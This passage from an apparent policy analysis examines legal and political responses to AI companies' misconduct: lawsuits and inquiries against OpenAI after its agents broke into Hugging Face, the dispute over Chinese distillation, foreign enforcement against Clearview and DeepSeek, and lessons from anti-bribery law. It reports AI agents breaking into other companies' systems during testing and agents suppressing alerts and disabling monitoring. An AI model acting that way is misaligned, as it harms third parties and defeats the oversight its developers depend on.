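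California avoided the problem of criminal intent by suing under civil laws. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames OpenAI's poor security practices. Foreseeability would not prove a hacking charge, but it is central to many civil claims about dangerous conduct.

One of the state's two theories is public nuisance. California cities and counties have used it in a lawsuit to make paint manufacturers help pay for removing lead paint from homes. The courts required proof that the manufacturers knew about the hazard when they promoted the paint. If a court applied the same standard here, California would have to show that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous, which is easier than showing that it knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

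Unlike lead paint, which stays on the wall, the attack on Hugging Face ended in July, so California has to persuade the court that the danger continues. It relies partly on the 80 or more losses of control and partly on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California also argues that nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not been open about it.

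The state's other theory is that OpenAI misled the public with its promises about safety and security, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in or meant to deceive, but it must identify statements specific enough to mislead people. That may be hard if the company mostly made general promises to take safety seriously.

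Because the state is seeking a penalty for each violation, the choice of legal theory could also affect the total penalty. A court that counted each misled Californian as a violation would find far more violations than one that counted each misbehaving agent.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, because Anthropic and Google are also Californian companies whose agents entered other companies' systems, and California has not sued them over it. But OpenAI has far more known incidents, so it was reasonable for the state to start with it.

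A more serious worry is that OpenAI's disclosures made the company easier to sue. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate in future. This is a respectable argument for leniency, unrelated to China. But it would justify a lighter penalty for a company that reports promptly, not immunity for one that learns of an attack from the victim. A legal duty to report would also weaken the argument, since companies would then face a penalty for staying silent.

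#### The private suit

LASST sued seven weeks before the state did. It is asking for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, but not for damages. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, notes that Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. This is a much weaker connection than Hugging Face would have, and OpenAI may well challenge it.

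An order to obey a law that already applies would still make the next break-in considerably riskier for OpenAI, because a court can punish a company that violates an order without a prosecutor first having to prove a hacking offence.

### The FTC and the European Commission

The FTC is the federal body best placed to avoid the problem of proving intent, because a business practice can be unfair or deceptive even if nobody intended harm. A spokesperson confirmed its investigation but gave no details, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so it is more likely to seek an order about future conduct, with fines if the company breaks it.

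The investigation is evidence that the Trump administration does not protect every important AI company. The same agency had cancelled the order against Rytr less than a year earlier. But the agency may have opened the new investigation partly to reassure the public, and it could still close the matter without acting.

The European Commission's requests concern how developers secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a report on the RubyGems incident, as the AI Act required. OpenAI had a duty to report in May, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking such duties until August. The Commission might still argue that the failure continued after it gained that power.

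European lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Office can use its strongest powers over an accident in testing. The Commission insists that developers must control serious risks from the start of a model's training until its retirement. But the powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model are written for models on the European market, and a model in testing may not be on the market yet. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin added that a developer could respond to a ban by retiring the model and using another.

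### What explains the federal restraint?

The five predictions of the competitiveness explanation fare unevenly here.

| Prediction | Evidence from the break-ins |
|---|---|
| Officials cite competitiveness | Trump did so when resisting new controls, but no official has given it as a reason for not filing charges |
| Domestic firms fare better than foreign ones | There is no known foreign developer whose agents did the same to American companies |
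| Leniency is greater when victims are abroad | No federal charges are public for victims at home or abroad |
| Leniency follows rivals' moves | Trump's position dates from before the break-ins, and he cited no particular Chinese action |
| Leniency shrinks when organised domestic victims appear | Enforcers became more active as incidents accumulated, but the victims did not lead the way |

Trump's statements are strong evidence about new rules because in May he gave the lead over China as his reason for a specific decision, which is more informative than a slogan. The Justice Department's silence about OpenAI is a separate matter, which the wording of the CFAA is enough to explain.

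The lack of a comparable case involving a foreign developer is a serious gap. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into an American company and federal prosecutors quickly brought charges, unclear law would hardly explain the difference in treatment. Europe offers a partial comparison because the Commission has no domestic company to protect in OpenAI's case, yet no European fine over these incidents has become public either. This suggests slow investigations and uncertain law hold back even enforcers with little reason to be lenient, although the Commission may also want to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

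The victims' role is less clear than it was in copyright. Authors and musicians organised and lobbied, while Hugging Face has not joined either lawsuit against OpenAI. Elected state officials seem to have responded to public alarm rather than to pressure from victims. The alarm crossed party lines, since the attorneys general of Alabama and Pennsylvania are Republicans and those of California and Delaware are Democrats. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday argued that innovation "cannot come at the expense of public safety". State officials share in the economic benefits of AI but carry less responsibility for rivalry with China, so their split with the president fits the competitiveness explanation. It also fits a simpler explanation, that state consumer law is easier to use than the CFAA.

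#### Donations and access

Critics in both parties instead blame AI companies' influence over the White House. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained of "too cozy a relationship" between the companies and White House staff. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, accused Trump of neglecting the problem because he thinks the companies' billionaire owners are on his side. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue* reports that technology companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied political committee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025.

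Such sums make capture plausible, but Trump refused to slow down even though Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei about doing so, so he was not simply following the most prominent executives. The executives may have wanted a slowdown without liability, however, and the industry did shape the official response, since Zuckerberg helped draft the voluntary framework.

Anthropic's treatment also complicates the idea that friendship with the president protected OpenAI. Anthropic's relationship with the government had broken down after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On that view, it should have been an easier target after its own models broke into three companies. Yet no federal charges against Anthropic have become public, and the FTC is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's incidents were smaller,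 so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that unclear law explains the lack of public charges better than personal favour does.

The FTC's decision should be more revealing than the absence of hacking charges. The law it enforces does not require intent, it has jurisdiction over developers that matter to the race with China, and its chairman has already rejected the idea that an agent's independence excuses the company behind it. The hacking statute's poor wording would therefore not explain a decision by the FTC to close the investigation despite good evidence of unsafe testing.

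## When the victims are in another country

The American response to the break-ins is a poor test of how states treat foreign victims, because federal prosecutors have announced no charges over victims at home either. A better test is the dispute over six Chinese companies that American officials accuse of copying the abilities of American AI models. If China punished those companies, most of the benefit would go to developers in a rival country. The domestic share of the harm, d in the earlier formula, is close to zero, so a government that counted only harm to its own residents would do nothing.

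### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model (the "teacher") and trains a cheaper model (the "student") on the useful answers. The developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it indefinitely. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one distillation project. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further.

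Distillation is closer to scraping than to hacking. It is at most a borderline case of agent misconduct, because people at the company decide what the software collects. But it is the subject of the largest current dispute in which one state wants another to restrain its AI companies.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six China-based companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around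 regional restrictions. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its scale and to the evasion.

The advisory describes methods in detail but gets some dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although they came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant a longer period, since DeepSeek kept updating its models, but the error is a reason to want more of the underlying evidence.

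They also believe that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. Reuters found government documents that encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but none that told companies to distil American models.

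#### China's defence and the law

US Commerce Department officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on the country's AI development.

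The Chinese position has some legal support. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and copyright may not help the American developers much. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, so a model's answers may belong to nobody. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether training on such answers is theft or only learning. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, but only through contract terms.

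The alleged deception is a stronger complaint. War on the Rocks, a security publication, distinguishes an ordinary breach of a user agreement, usually a civil matter, from a fraudulent scheme to gain access with invented identities. Anthropic reported in February that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices*.

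China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law arguably applies here, because it covers taking a competitor's data by fraud. But an American developer would struggle to use it, because the law also requires disruption of the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. A better test of whether the victims' nationality matters would be a Chinese developer suing a Chinese rival over the same conduct. If the rival lost, and regulators still ignored foreign complaints based on similar evidence, nationality would be the most likely reason.

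#### How much distillation helped

The more distillation helps Chinese developers, the more China would lose by stopping it. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

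The second view is more plausible. A student model cannot acquire all of its teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs a lot of computing power. According to War on the Rocks, stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without halting it, and Moonshot's work on coordinating groups of agents is an example of a capability developed at home. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges officials to establish how much distillation contributes before imposing new restrictions. Both sides also have reasons to skew their estimates, since American officials want support for tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

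In 2023, ByteDance's founder reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). If a leading company can follow such a rule voluntarily, the Chinese government could probably impose one without crippling the industry.

American companies also distil their competitors' models. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had done so to some extent with OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. No American agency has publicly accused xAI of anything comparable. This looks like the favouritism the second test predicts, but Musk did not admit to using false accounts or to copying on the scale alleged against companies in China.

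The victims' government can also penalize leniency. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American think tank IAPS, recommends using the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, and considering sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property theft. The United States announced further limits on chip sales to China in November 2026. Chip controls have many purposes and would probably exist anyway. But if Chinese officials expected leniency over distillation to reduce China's access to chips, they would have another reason to enforce, one not included in the simple formula.

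### American copying of foreign works

On 1 September 2026, a week before the advisory, the US Justice Department supported OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the New York Times and other publishers. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that the department called training on protected text fair use and warned that requiring licences would give a "competitive advantage to foreign adversaries". Klaassen argues that Washington cannot consistently defend this copying while condemning Chinese companies for training on the outputs of American models.

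The brief is strong evidence for the first test, because officials cited competitiveness in a legal document about a particular case. It is weaker evidence that they care less about foreigners, because the New York Times is an American company and the department's argument would leave American publishers as exposed as foreign ones.

Foreign authors can do worse than American ones even when no one intends it. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books covered only those registered with the US Copyright Office. Writers in most countries don't need to register their work at home, so many foreign authors whose books were pirated probably received nothing.

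Klaassen's comparison fails in one important respect, because much of the text that American developers copied was on pages anyone could open, whereas the Chinese companies allegedly lied to reach services that had excluded them. This does not excuse all the American copying, since Anthropic also downloaded millions of pirated books. In another respect, the comparison understates the case against American developers, because copyright protects novels and news articles but may not protect a model's answers.

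The victims' chances in court also differ. An author can sue Anthropic in the United States and collect damages if the author wins. Anthropic would find it much harder to recover money from Moonshot, so the American government's complaint partly takes the place of a lawsuit.

### When a foreign regulator acts

If a company's home state does nothing, the victims' state can try to act against the company. How well this works depends largely on whether the company has money, staff or customers there.

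| Date | Foreign regulator's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI nearly €100 million in total | No known payment |
| May 2022 | Britain fined Clearview more than £7.5 million | Appeal hearing in October 2026 |
| January 2025 | Italy ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | The app had already left Italian app stores the day before |
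| February 2025 | South Korea got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads | The app returned in April after privacy changes |
| April 2025 | The EU fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million | The White House called the fines extortion |
| September 2025 | The EU fined Google €2.95 billion | President Trump threatened a trade investigation |
| December 2025 | The EU fined the social network X €120 million | US officials threatened European companies |

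#### Clearview AI

Clearview, the American company that scraped billions of faces from the internet, shows how little a fine can achieve on its own. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that EU privacy law did not apply to it, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). It filed no objection and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. France had already added €5.2 million to its €20 million fine because Clearview defied an order to stop.

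The privacy group noyb says Clearview ignores European fines and bans because nobody enforces them. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face prison (The Star, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). The Dutch authority has also considered holding managers personally liable. Managers who travel to Europe are easier to reach than a company that has no assets there.

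Clearview did contest the British fine. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. The next appeal concerns how far British privacy law covers a foreign company whose clients are foreign police and security bodies (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

Much of Clearview's immunity exists because American courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. This rule is far older than AI and applies to every industry. It protects a foreign company's American rivals and suppliers equally, so it is poor evidence of a policy to help AI.

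American officials could still protect the victims. A 2006 law lets the FTC act against unfair practices that harm people abroad if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. The agency has announced no case against Clearview. Competitiveness is one possible reason. Another is that the government is a customer. Techdirt reports that US immigration authorities have spent heavily on Clearview's services.

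American victims have had better access to the courts, but not clearly better results. Clearview settled a group of privacy lawsuits by offering the claimants a stake in the company. Lawyers valued the stake at more than $50 million. In 2026 an appeals court threw out the deal, partly because its benefits were "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

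A European office doesn't guarantee payment either. Ireland's data protection regulator oversees many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable, so Google's €403 million fine in September 2026, which Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026) reported, joined many others awaiting payment. Unlike Clearview, Google has European assets and customers to lose if it eventually refuses to pay.

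#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek gave Italy much the same answer as Clearview gave the Dutch, claiming that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply. Italy's data protection authority had asked how the company used Italians' data, and two days later ordered it to stop processing that data. South Korea's regulator had more success because DeepSeek wanted to stay in the country. The company acknowledged that it had neglected Korean privacy law, suspended downloads, and returned about ten weeks later with a revised privacy policy.

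Banning a foreign company from a country's market is a much better threat than a fine when the company wants customers there. A ban is nearly useless against a scraper whose customers are elsewhere, and it would do little about an agent that breaks into a server in that country during a test in the developer's own country.

Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, citing security risks to their data. Their concern was that Chinese law can compel companies to hand over information. They imposed no equivalent ban on ChatGPT, so they treated the companies differently by nationality, but this had little to do with protecting a domestic AI industry.

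### Trade pressure against foreign enforcement

The American government declines to collect foreign fines, and in February 2025 President Trump also signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules aimed at American technology companies. Most of the disputes that followed concerned competition law and social media, so they show how far the government will go to protect these companies, but not how far it will go over the conduct of their AI agents.

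When the EU fined Google over its advertising business that September, Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. After the EU fined X in December, American trade officials threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named the AI developer Mistral among them. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four campaigners against online abuse from entering the country.

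The threats did not stop the fines, although the Commission reportedly delayed Google's by a few days because its trade commissioner was worried about tariffs. Canada, however, withdrew a tax on large digital companies in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The threats may have their greatest effect by discouraging regulators from opening cases at all, and outsiders cannot count the cases that were never opened.

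This pressure is better evidence for the competitiveness explanation than Clearview's unpaid fines, because officials chose to apply it and named the companies they wanted to protect. But there are other motives. American officials described the fine on X mainly as an attack on free speech, and governments have long lobbied for their exporters in industries with no race to win.

### Do regulators punish foreign firms more?

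American officials often complain that Europe singles out successful American companies, and some European politicians have made the complaint plausible. Aaronson quotes Breton as promising, while in office, that "European data will be used for European companies in priority". Aaronson also notes that rules can favour domestic producers without anyone intending it, so the wording of a law does not settle whether it favours them.

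The best study of the complaint is about merger control, under which the European Commission reviews large takeovers and can block them or impose conditions. In *Is E.U. Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018) examined more than 5,000 mergers notified between 1990 and 2014 to test whether the Commission intervened more often when the buyer came from outside the EU, after allowing for other differences between the deals. They found no evidence of systematic protectionism, and their results suggested that the Commission was slightly less likely to intervene against buyers from outside the EU.

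That is reassuring about the Commission's general habits, especially because famous cases, such as its veto of General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, had suggested bias. But an average over thousands of mergers could hide favouritism in a few strategic industries. Companies that expected a hostile review may also have abandoned their deals before notifying anyone. The data end in 2014, before governments saw AI as a contest between nations.

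There is no equally good study of data protection fines. The largest fines have gone mostly to American companies and the Chinese-owned TikTok, but the maximum fine rises with worldwide turnover, so an impartial regulator would also give the biggest fines to the biggest companies.

Disagreements among European regulators are more informative, because they concern the same company and the same conduct. In December 2020 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp up to €50 million. Other countries' regulators objected, the joint European board made Ireland reconsider the amount, and Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021. In July 2022 Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. The board insisted on one, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023.

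In both cases, the country that benefited from the company's jobs and taxes preferred the lighter penalty, and the regulators who wanted a heavier one represented users in other countries. These cases are some of the best evidence for the third test. The companies were American, which suggests that a government may protect any business it hosts, whoever owns it. Irish officials also had legal reasons, including doubts about whether a heavy fine would be proportionate, so the two cases do not prove that Ireland's economic interest decided its position.

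#### Few domestic firms to favour

Every comparison of this kind is difficult in AI because most of the largest AI and platform companies are American or Chinese, so a European regulator has few domestic companies of similar size to compare them with. In 2023, the EU named the first six "gatekeepers" subject to its strictest competition rules for digital platforms. Five were American and one was Chinese. Bias against foreign companies could explain that list, but so could neutral size thresholds in a market that foreign companies dominate.

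The same problem makes some governments look more principled than they are. A country without a large AI industry has little domestic misconduct to tolerate. If it punishes an American developer, it protects its own residents while the United States bears most of the competitive loss. We therefore cannot infer from its strictness towards foreign companies how it would treat a domestic one.

The United States may seem unusually lenient because it has so many leading developers and therefore more opportunities to be lenient. A fair test would follow one country before and after it became home to an important AI company, or compare how it treats domestic and foreign companies of similar size when their conduct is similar.

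France comes closest to such a case. Mistral was founded in Paris in April 2023 and was soon the country's best hope of competing with American developers. That November, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the most general AI models in the EU's AI Act, and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. The final law kept binding duties. France's position fits the competitiveness explanation. But Mistral also lobbied hard, with a former French digital minister among its advisers, so regulatory capture explains the position about as well.

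## How other fields limited competitive leniency

France had an obvious reason to protect Mistral, and governments have long had similar reasons to be lenient in other fields. If a company wins a foreign contract with a bribe, its home country gets the jobs and taxes, while most of the harm falls on the country whose official took the money. A country that registers unsafe ships collects fees from their owners, and the oil they spill usually reaches other countries' coasts. Some states shelter criminals who hack foreigners. Other governments have tried to limit leniency in all three fields, and the best evidence on whether this works comes from foreign bribery.

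### Foreign bribery

The United States was the first country to make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials, in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977. American companies complained that they were losing business to foreign rivals that could still pay bribes. Congress responded in 1988 by keeping the law and requiring negotiations to get other countries to adopt similar ones, which led to stricter rules abroad.

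The result was the Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, which the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, negotiated with several other countries. The convention now has 46 members, according to *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026). Each must punish its own companies for paying bribes abroad.

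Under Article 5, as published by the OECD, investigations and prosecutions "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest", by the possible effect on relations with another state, or by who the suspects are. In the earlier model, this means prosecutors must ignore L. They must also treat a national champion like any other company. No AI treaty contains a comparable rule.

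#### Peer review

The Convention relies on peer review, in which members examine one another's performance and publish reports. It has no court and cannot fine a member that ignores it. Phase 1 checks whether a country has passed the right laws, and Phase 2 checks whether it applies them. Phase 3, which began in 2010, focuses on enforcement, including the number of cases that reach court. The country under review cannot veto the report, and harsh findings can embarrass its government and hurt its companies' reputations abroad.

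Crippa and colleagues counted 259 bribery cases that members enforced from 2005 to 2009, and 641 from 2010 to 2014. Prosecutors' growing experience may explain part of the increase. But cases also nearly doubled around each country's own Phase 3 review, from 355 in the five years before it to 674 in the five years after.

American prosecutors applied a different kind of pressure by charging foreign companies directly. Of the 1,445 cross-border bribery cases that Crippa and colleagues recorded between 2000 and 2019, 231 first came to light through American action against a foreign company accused of bribing officials in another country. Acorn and Allen, in *Transnational Legal Spillover*, found little sign that such cases shamed the companies' home states into acting. Once they allowed for how much each country exported to corrupt markets, an American case against a foreign company no longer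 predicted enforcement by its home state.

#### The BAE investigation

An investigation into Britain's largest arms manufacturer strained the country's commitment to Article 5. In 2004 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) began investigating whether BAE Systems had paid bribes in connection with the Al-Yamamah contracts to supply military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. BAE denied it. The High Court's judgment in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008), a case brought by two campaign groups, describes how the investigation ended.

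In November 2005 BAE's lawyers asked the attorney general to stop the SFO's investigation, partly because Britain would probably lose its largest export contract in a decade. An SFO investigator replied by quoting Article 5. A year earlier, the attorney general had assured the OECD that Britain would not drop a case because of the considerations Article 5 forbids. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, listed commercial considerations anyway, along with security ones. The treaty still seemed to be working in January 2006, when the attorney general and the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, decided to continue the investigation.

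In July 2006 the SFO was about to get access to Swiss bank accounts. Saudi representatives then threatened to cancel a contract for Typhoon fighters and end close intelligence cooperation, according to the campaigners' account, which the government did not dispute in court. Prime Minister Tony Blair warned the attorney general that security cooperation could collapse, and the British ambassador told Wardle that lives on British streets were at risk. Wardle closed the investigation in December, and the SFO announced that it had given no weight to commercial interests.

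The High Court ruled in April 2008 that Wardle had acted unlawfully by giving in to a threat. It did not decide whether he had violated Article 5, but explained why the article is easy to evade. The article lets prosecutors consider national security but not relations with other states, even though a country's security depends partly on those relations. A government that wants to protect a valuable relationship can nearly always find some security risk in losing it. The judges thought the article could achieve its purpose only if prosecutors could not drop a case on security grounds unless that was the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. They left the final interpretation to the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, which runs the peer reviews.

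In July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed the ruling. According to the legal blog Head of Legal, the Lords asked only whether Wardle was entitled to weigh public safety against the investigation as he did. Lord Bingham doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise. The Lords also declined to interpret the Convention, partly because a British court's interpretation could limit the government's role in agreeing on a common one with other members. The campaigners therefore could not use Article 5 to reopen the case.

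The working group could criticise Britain but could not reverse the decision either. In March 2007 the OECD (2007) reported "serious concerns" and ordered another examination. Transparency International's *UK actions on Saudi defence contract are blow to Anti-Bribery Convention* (2007) reports that Britain admitted withholding key information from the reviewers. The review, published in October 2008, called for urgent reforms and for protection of the SFO's independence, as The Independent reported. Parliament passed a much stricter Bribery Act in 2010.

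Before the SFO closed its investigation, one of its officials warned that the United States might take up the case, which it did. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty to American charges that included making false statements about its anti-bribery controls, and paid $400 million. Peer review may have helped change British law, but only American prosecutors imposed a penalty connected with the Saudi contracts.

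The case also weakens the first of the five tests. If a treaty forbids officials to cite economic reasons, they have an incentive to cite other reasons, so their silence about competitiveness proves little. The security fear was probably genuine here, because it persuaded a director who had already rejected the commercial argument.

#### The American pause

President Trump, by contrast, openly gave an economic motive. In February 2025 he told the Justice Department to review its existing FCPA cases and to open no new ones for 180 days unless the attorney general made an exception. The White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025) said officials had stretched the law "beyond proper bounds" and objected to enforcement that "harms American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security".

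The president gave competitiveness as a reason for suspending enforcement of a law that Congress had left unchanged, which is unusually direct evidence that competitiveness can cause leniency. The order is hard to reconcile with Article 5. It also treats competitiveness as part of national security, the kind of broad definition that had worried the High Court.

The department ended the pause in June. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025), prosecutors should consider whether a bribe helped a drug cartel, deprived an identifiable American company of business, or affected a sector such as defence or critical infrastructure, and whether a foreign authority is willing and able to take the case. They should not pursue routine business courtesies. A senior official must approve each new investigation.

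The guidelines disclaim any focus on a company's nationality, but the question about American victims will probably help American companies in practice. If an American company pays a bribe to beat a French bidder, it may not have harmed any American competitor. A neutrally worded rule can thus produce two of the predicted patterns: better treatment of domestic companies and more leniency when the victims are foreign.

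The most significant FCPA actions have overwhelmingly been against foreign companies, according to a footnote in the guidelines, which undermines the economic case for the pause. If so, strict enforcement has cost America's rivals a great deal, though American companies also pay for lawyers and compliance staff. A better argument for restraint is that other countries should prosecute their own companies instead of leaving the work to the United States.

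Prosecutors still enforced the law in some cases. Jenner & Block's *Back in Action* (2025) notes that they dropped some cases that were heading for trial and continued with others. Federal prosecutors also usually have five years to bring charges, so a company that paid a bribe in 2025 could still face charges under the next president.

#### Did companies bribe less?

Bribery is hard to measure because a company that fears prosecution has more reason to lie about it. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, addressed this with a list experiment in yearly surveys of businesses in Vietnam from 2010 to 2016. In a list experiment, some respondents see a list of harmless activities, and others see the same list with bribery added. Each reports only how many activities apply, so nobody admits to a particular one. The difference between the two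 groups' averages estimates the share that paid bribes.

About a quarter of the foreign companies had paid "informal fees" to register their businesses. The researchers compared companies that entered Vietnam before Phase 3 began with those that entered later. The share of companies from member countries that paid such bribes fell by nearly 20 percentage points, but the change depended on how seriously the home country enforced the Convention.

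| Company's home country | Bribery at registration after Phase 3 began |
|---|---|
| Member that actively enforced the Convention | Fell |
| Member with weak enforcement | Stayed about the same |
| Non-member | Rose |

This is good evidence that enforcing the Convention mattered more than signing it, although few of the companies came from countries that actively enforced it. The researchers found no clear effect on kickbacks for government contracts, which 19% of companies had paid. Most of the companies also came from Japan and South Korea, which belong to the Convention, or Taiwan and Singapore, which do not.

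The increase among outsiders may have been a side effect of the Convention. *“Leakage” in international regulatory regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal model in which enforcement reduces bribery by members' companies and increases it among their competitors. When members' companies stop bribing or leave a corrupt market, their competitors have a better chance of winning business there, which makes paying a bribe more worthwhile. In Vietnam, the increase among outsiders was large enough to offset the fall among members' companies, according to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*.

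If that explanation is right, the Vietnamese result overstates how much members' companies improved. Jensen and Malesky used companies from outside the Convention to estimate what members' companies would have done without it, and the Convention would have pushed those outside companies to bribe more. Members' companies would still show some improvement, because their own rate of bribery also fell.

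Crippa and colleagues looked for the same pattern worldwide. They used 658 alleged bribery cases that first emerged outside the company's home country, so that a country would not look more corrupt just because it prosecuted its own companies more often. In markets where companies under the stricter regime had few competitors outside it, their bribery fell by roughly as much as its earlier average. At the highest levels of competition, companies outside the regime added nearly two cases for every one that the regulated companies gave up. The data include only discovered bribes, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its exact size.

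Companies that refuse to bribe may lose less than they fear. In a separate study of 3,871 firms between 2006 and 2011, Crippa found that those subject to anti-bribery laws were 27% more likely than unregulated ones to invest in moderately corrupt countries, and 52% less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones. A strict law at home may give a company a credible excuse to refuse a bribe, which helps where officials will still deal with a company that doesn't pay. In those markets, enforcement could give companies a competitive advantage.

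#### How far the comparison with agents goes

Foreign bribery resembles misconduct by a leading developer's agents because both involve a known company whose home state can demand its records. But somebody at the company usually decides to pay a bribe, so prosecutors can look for emails and bank transfers that prove intent, whereas nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face.

Leakage would probably be worse for AI agents than for bribery. The Convention's original signatories accounted for about 85% of the world's overseas direct investment, whereas an agreement on agents that excluded China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers. The risk of leakage also depends on the type of misconduct. A developer that scrapes forbidden websites gains an advantage when its rivals stop, much as a company that pays bribes does. An accidental break-in during a test wins no customers, so strict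 enforcement against one developer gives its rivals little reason to allow more break-ins.

### Ship registration

A ship has the nationality of the country whose flag it flies, and that country must enforce safety, pollution and labour rules on board. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and country but does not define it, so owners can choose among many countries. Many register their ships where they do no other business because taxes are low, they can hire cheap foreign crews and, in some cases, supervision is weak. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity.

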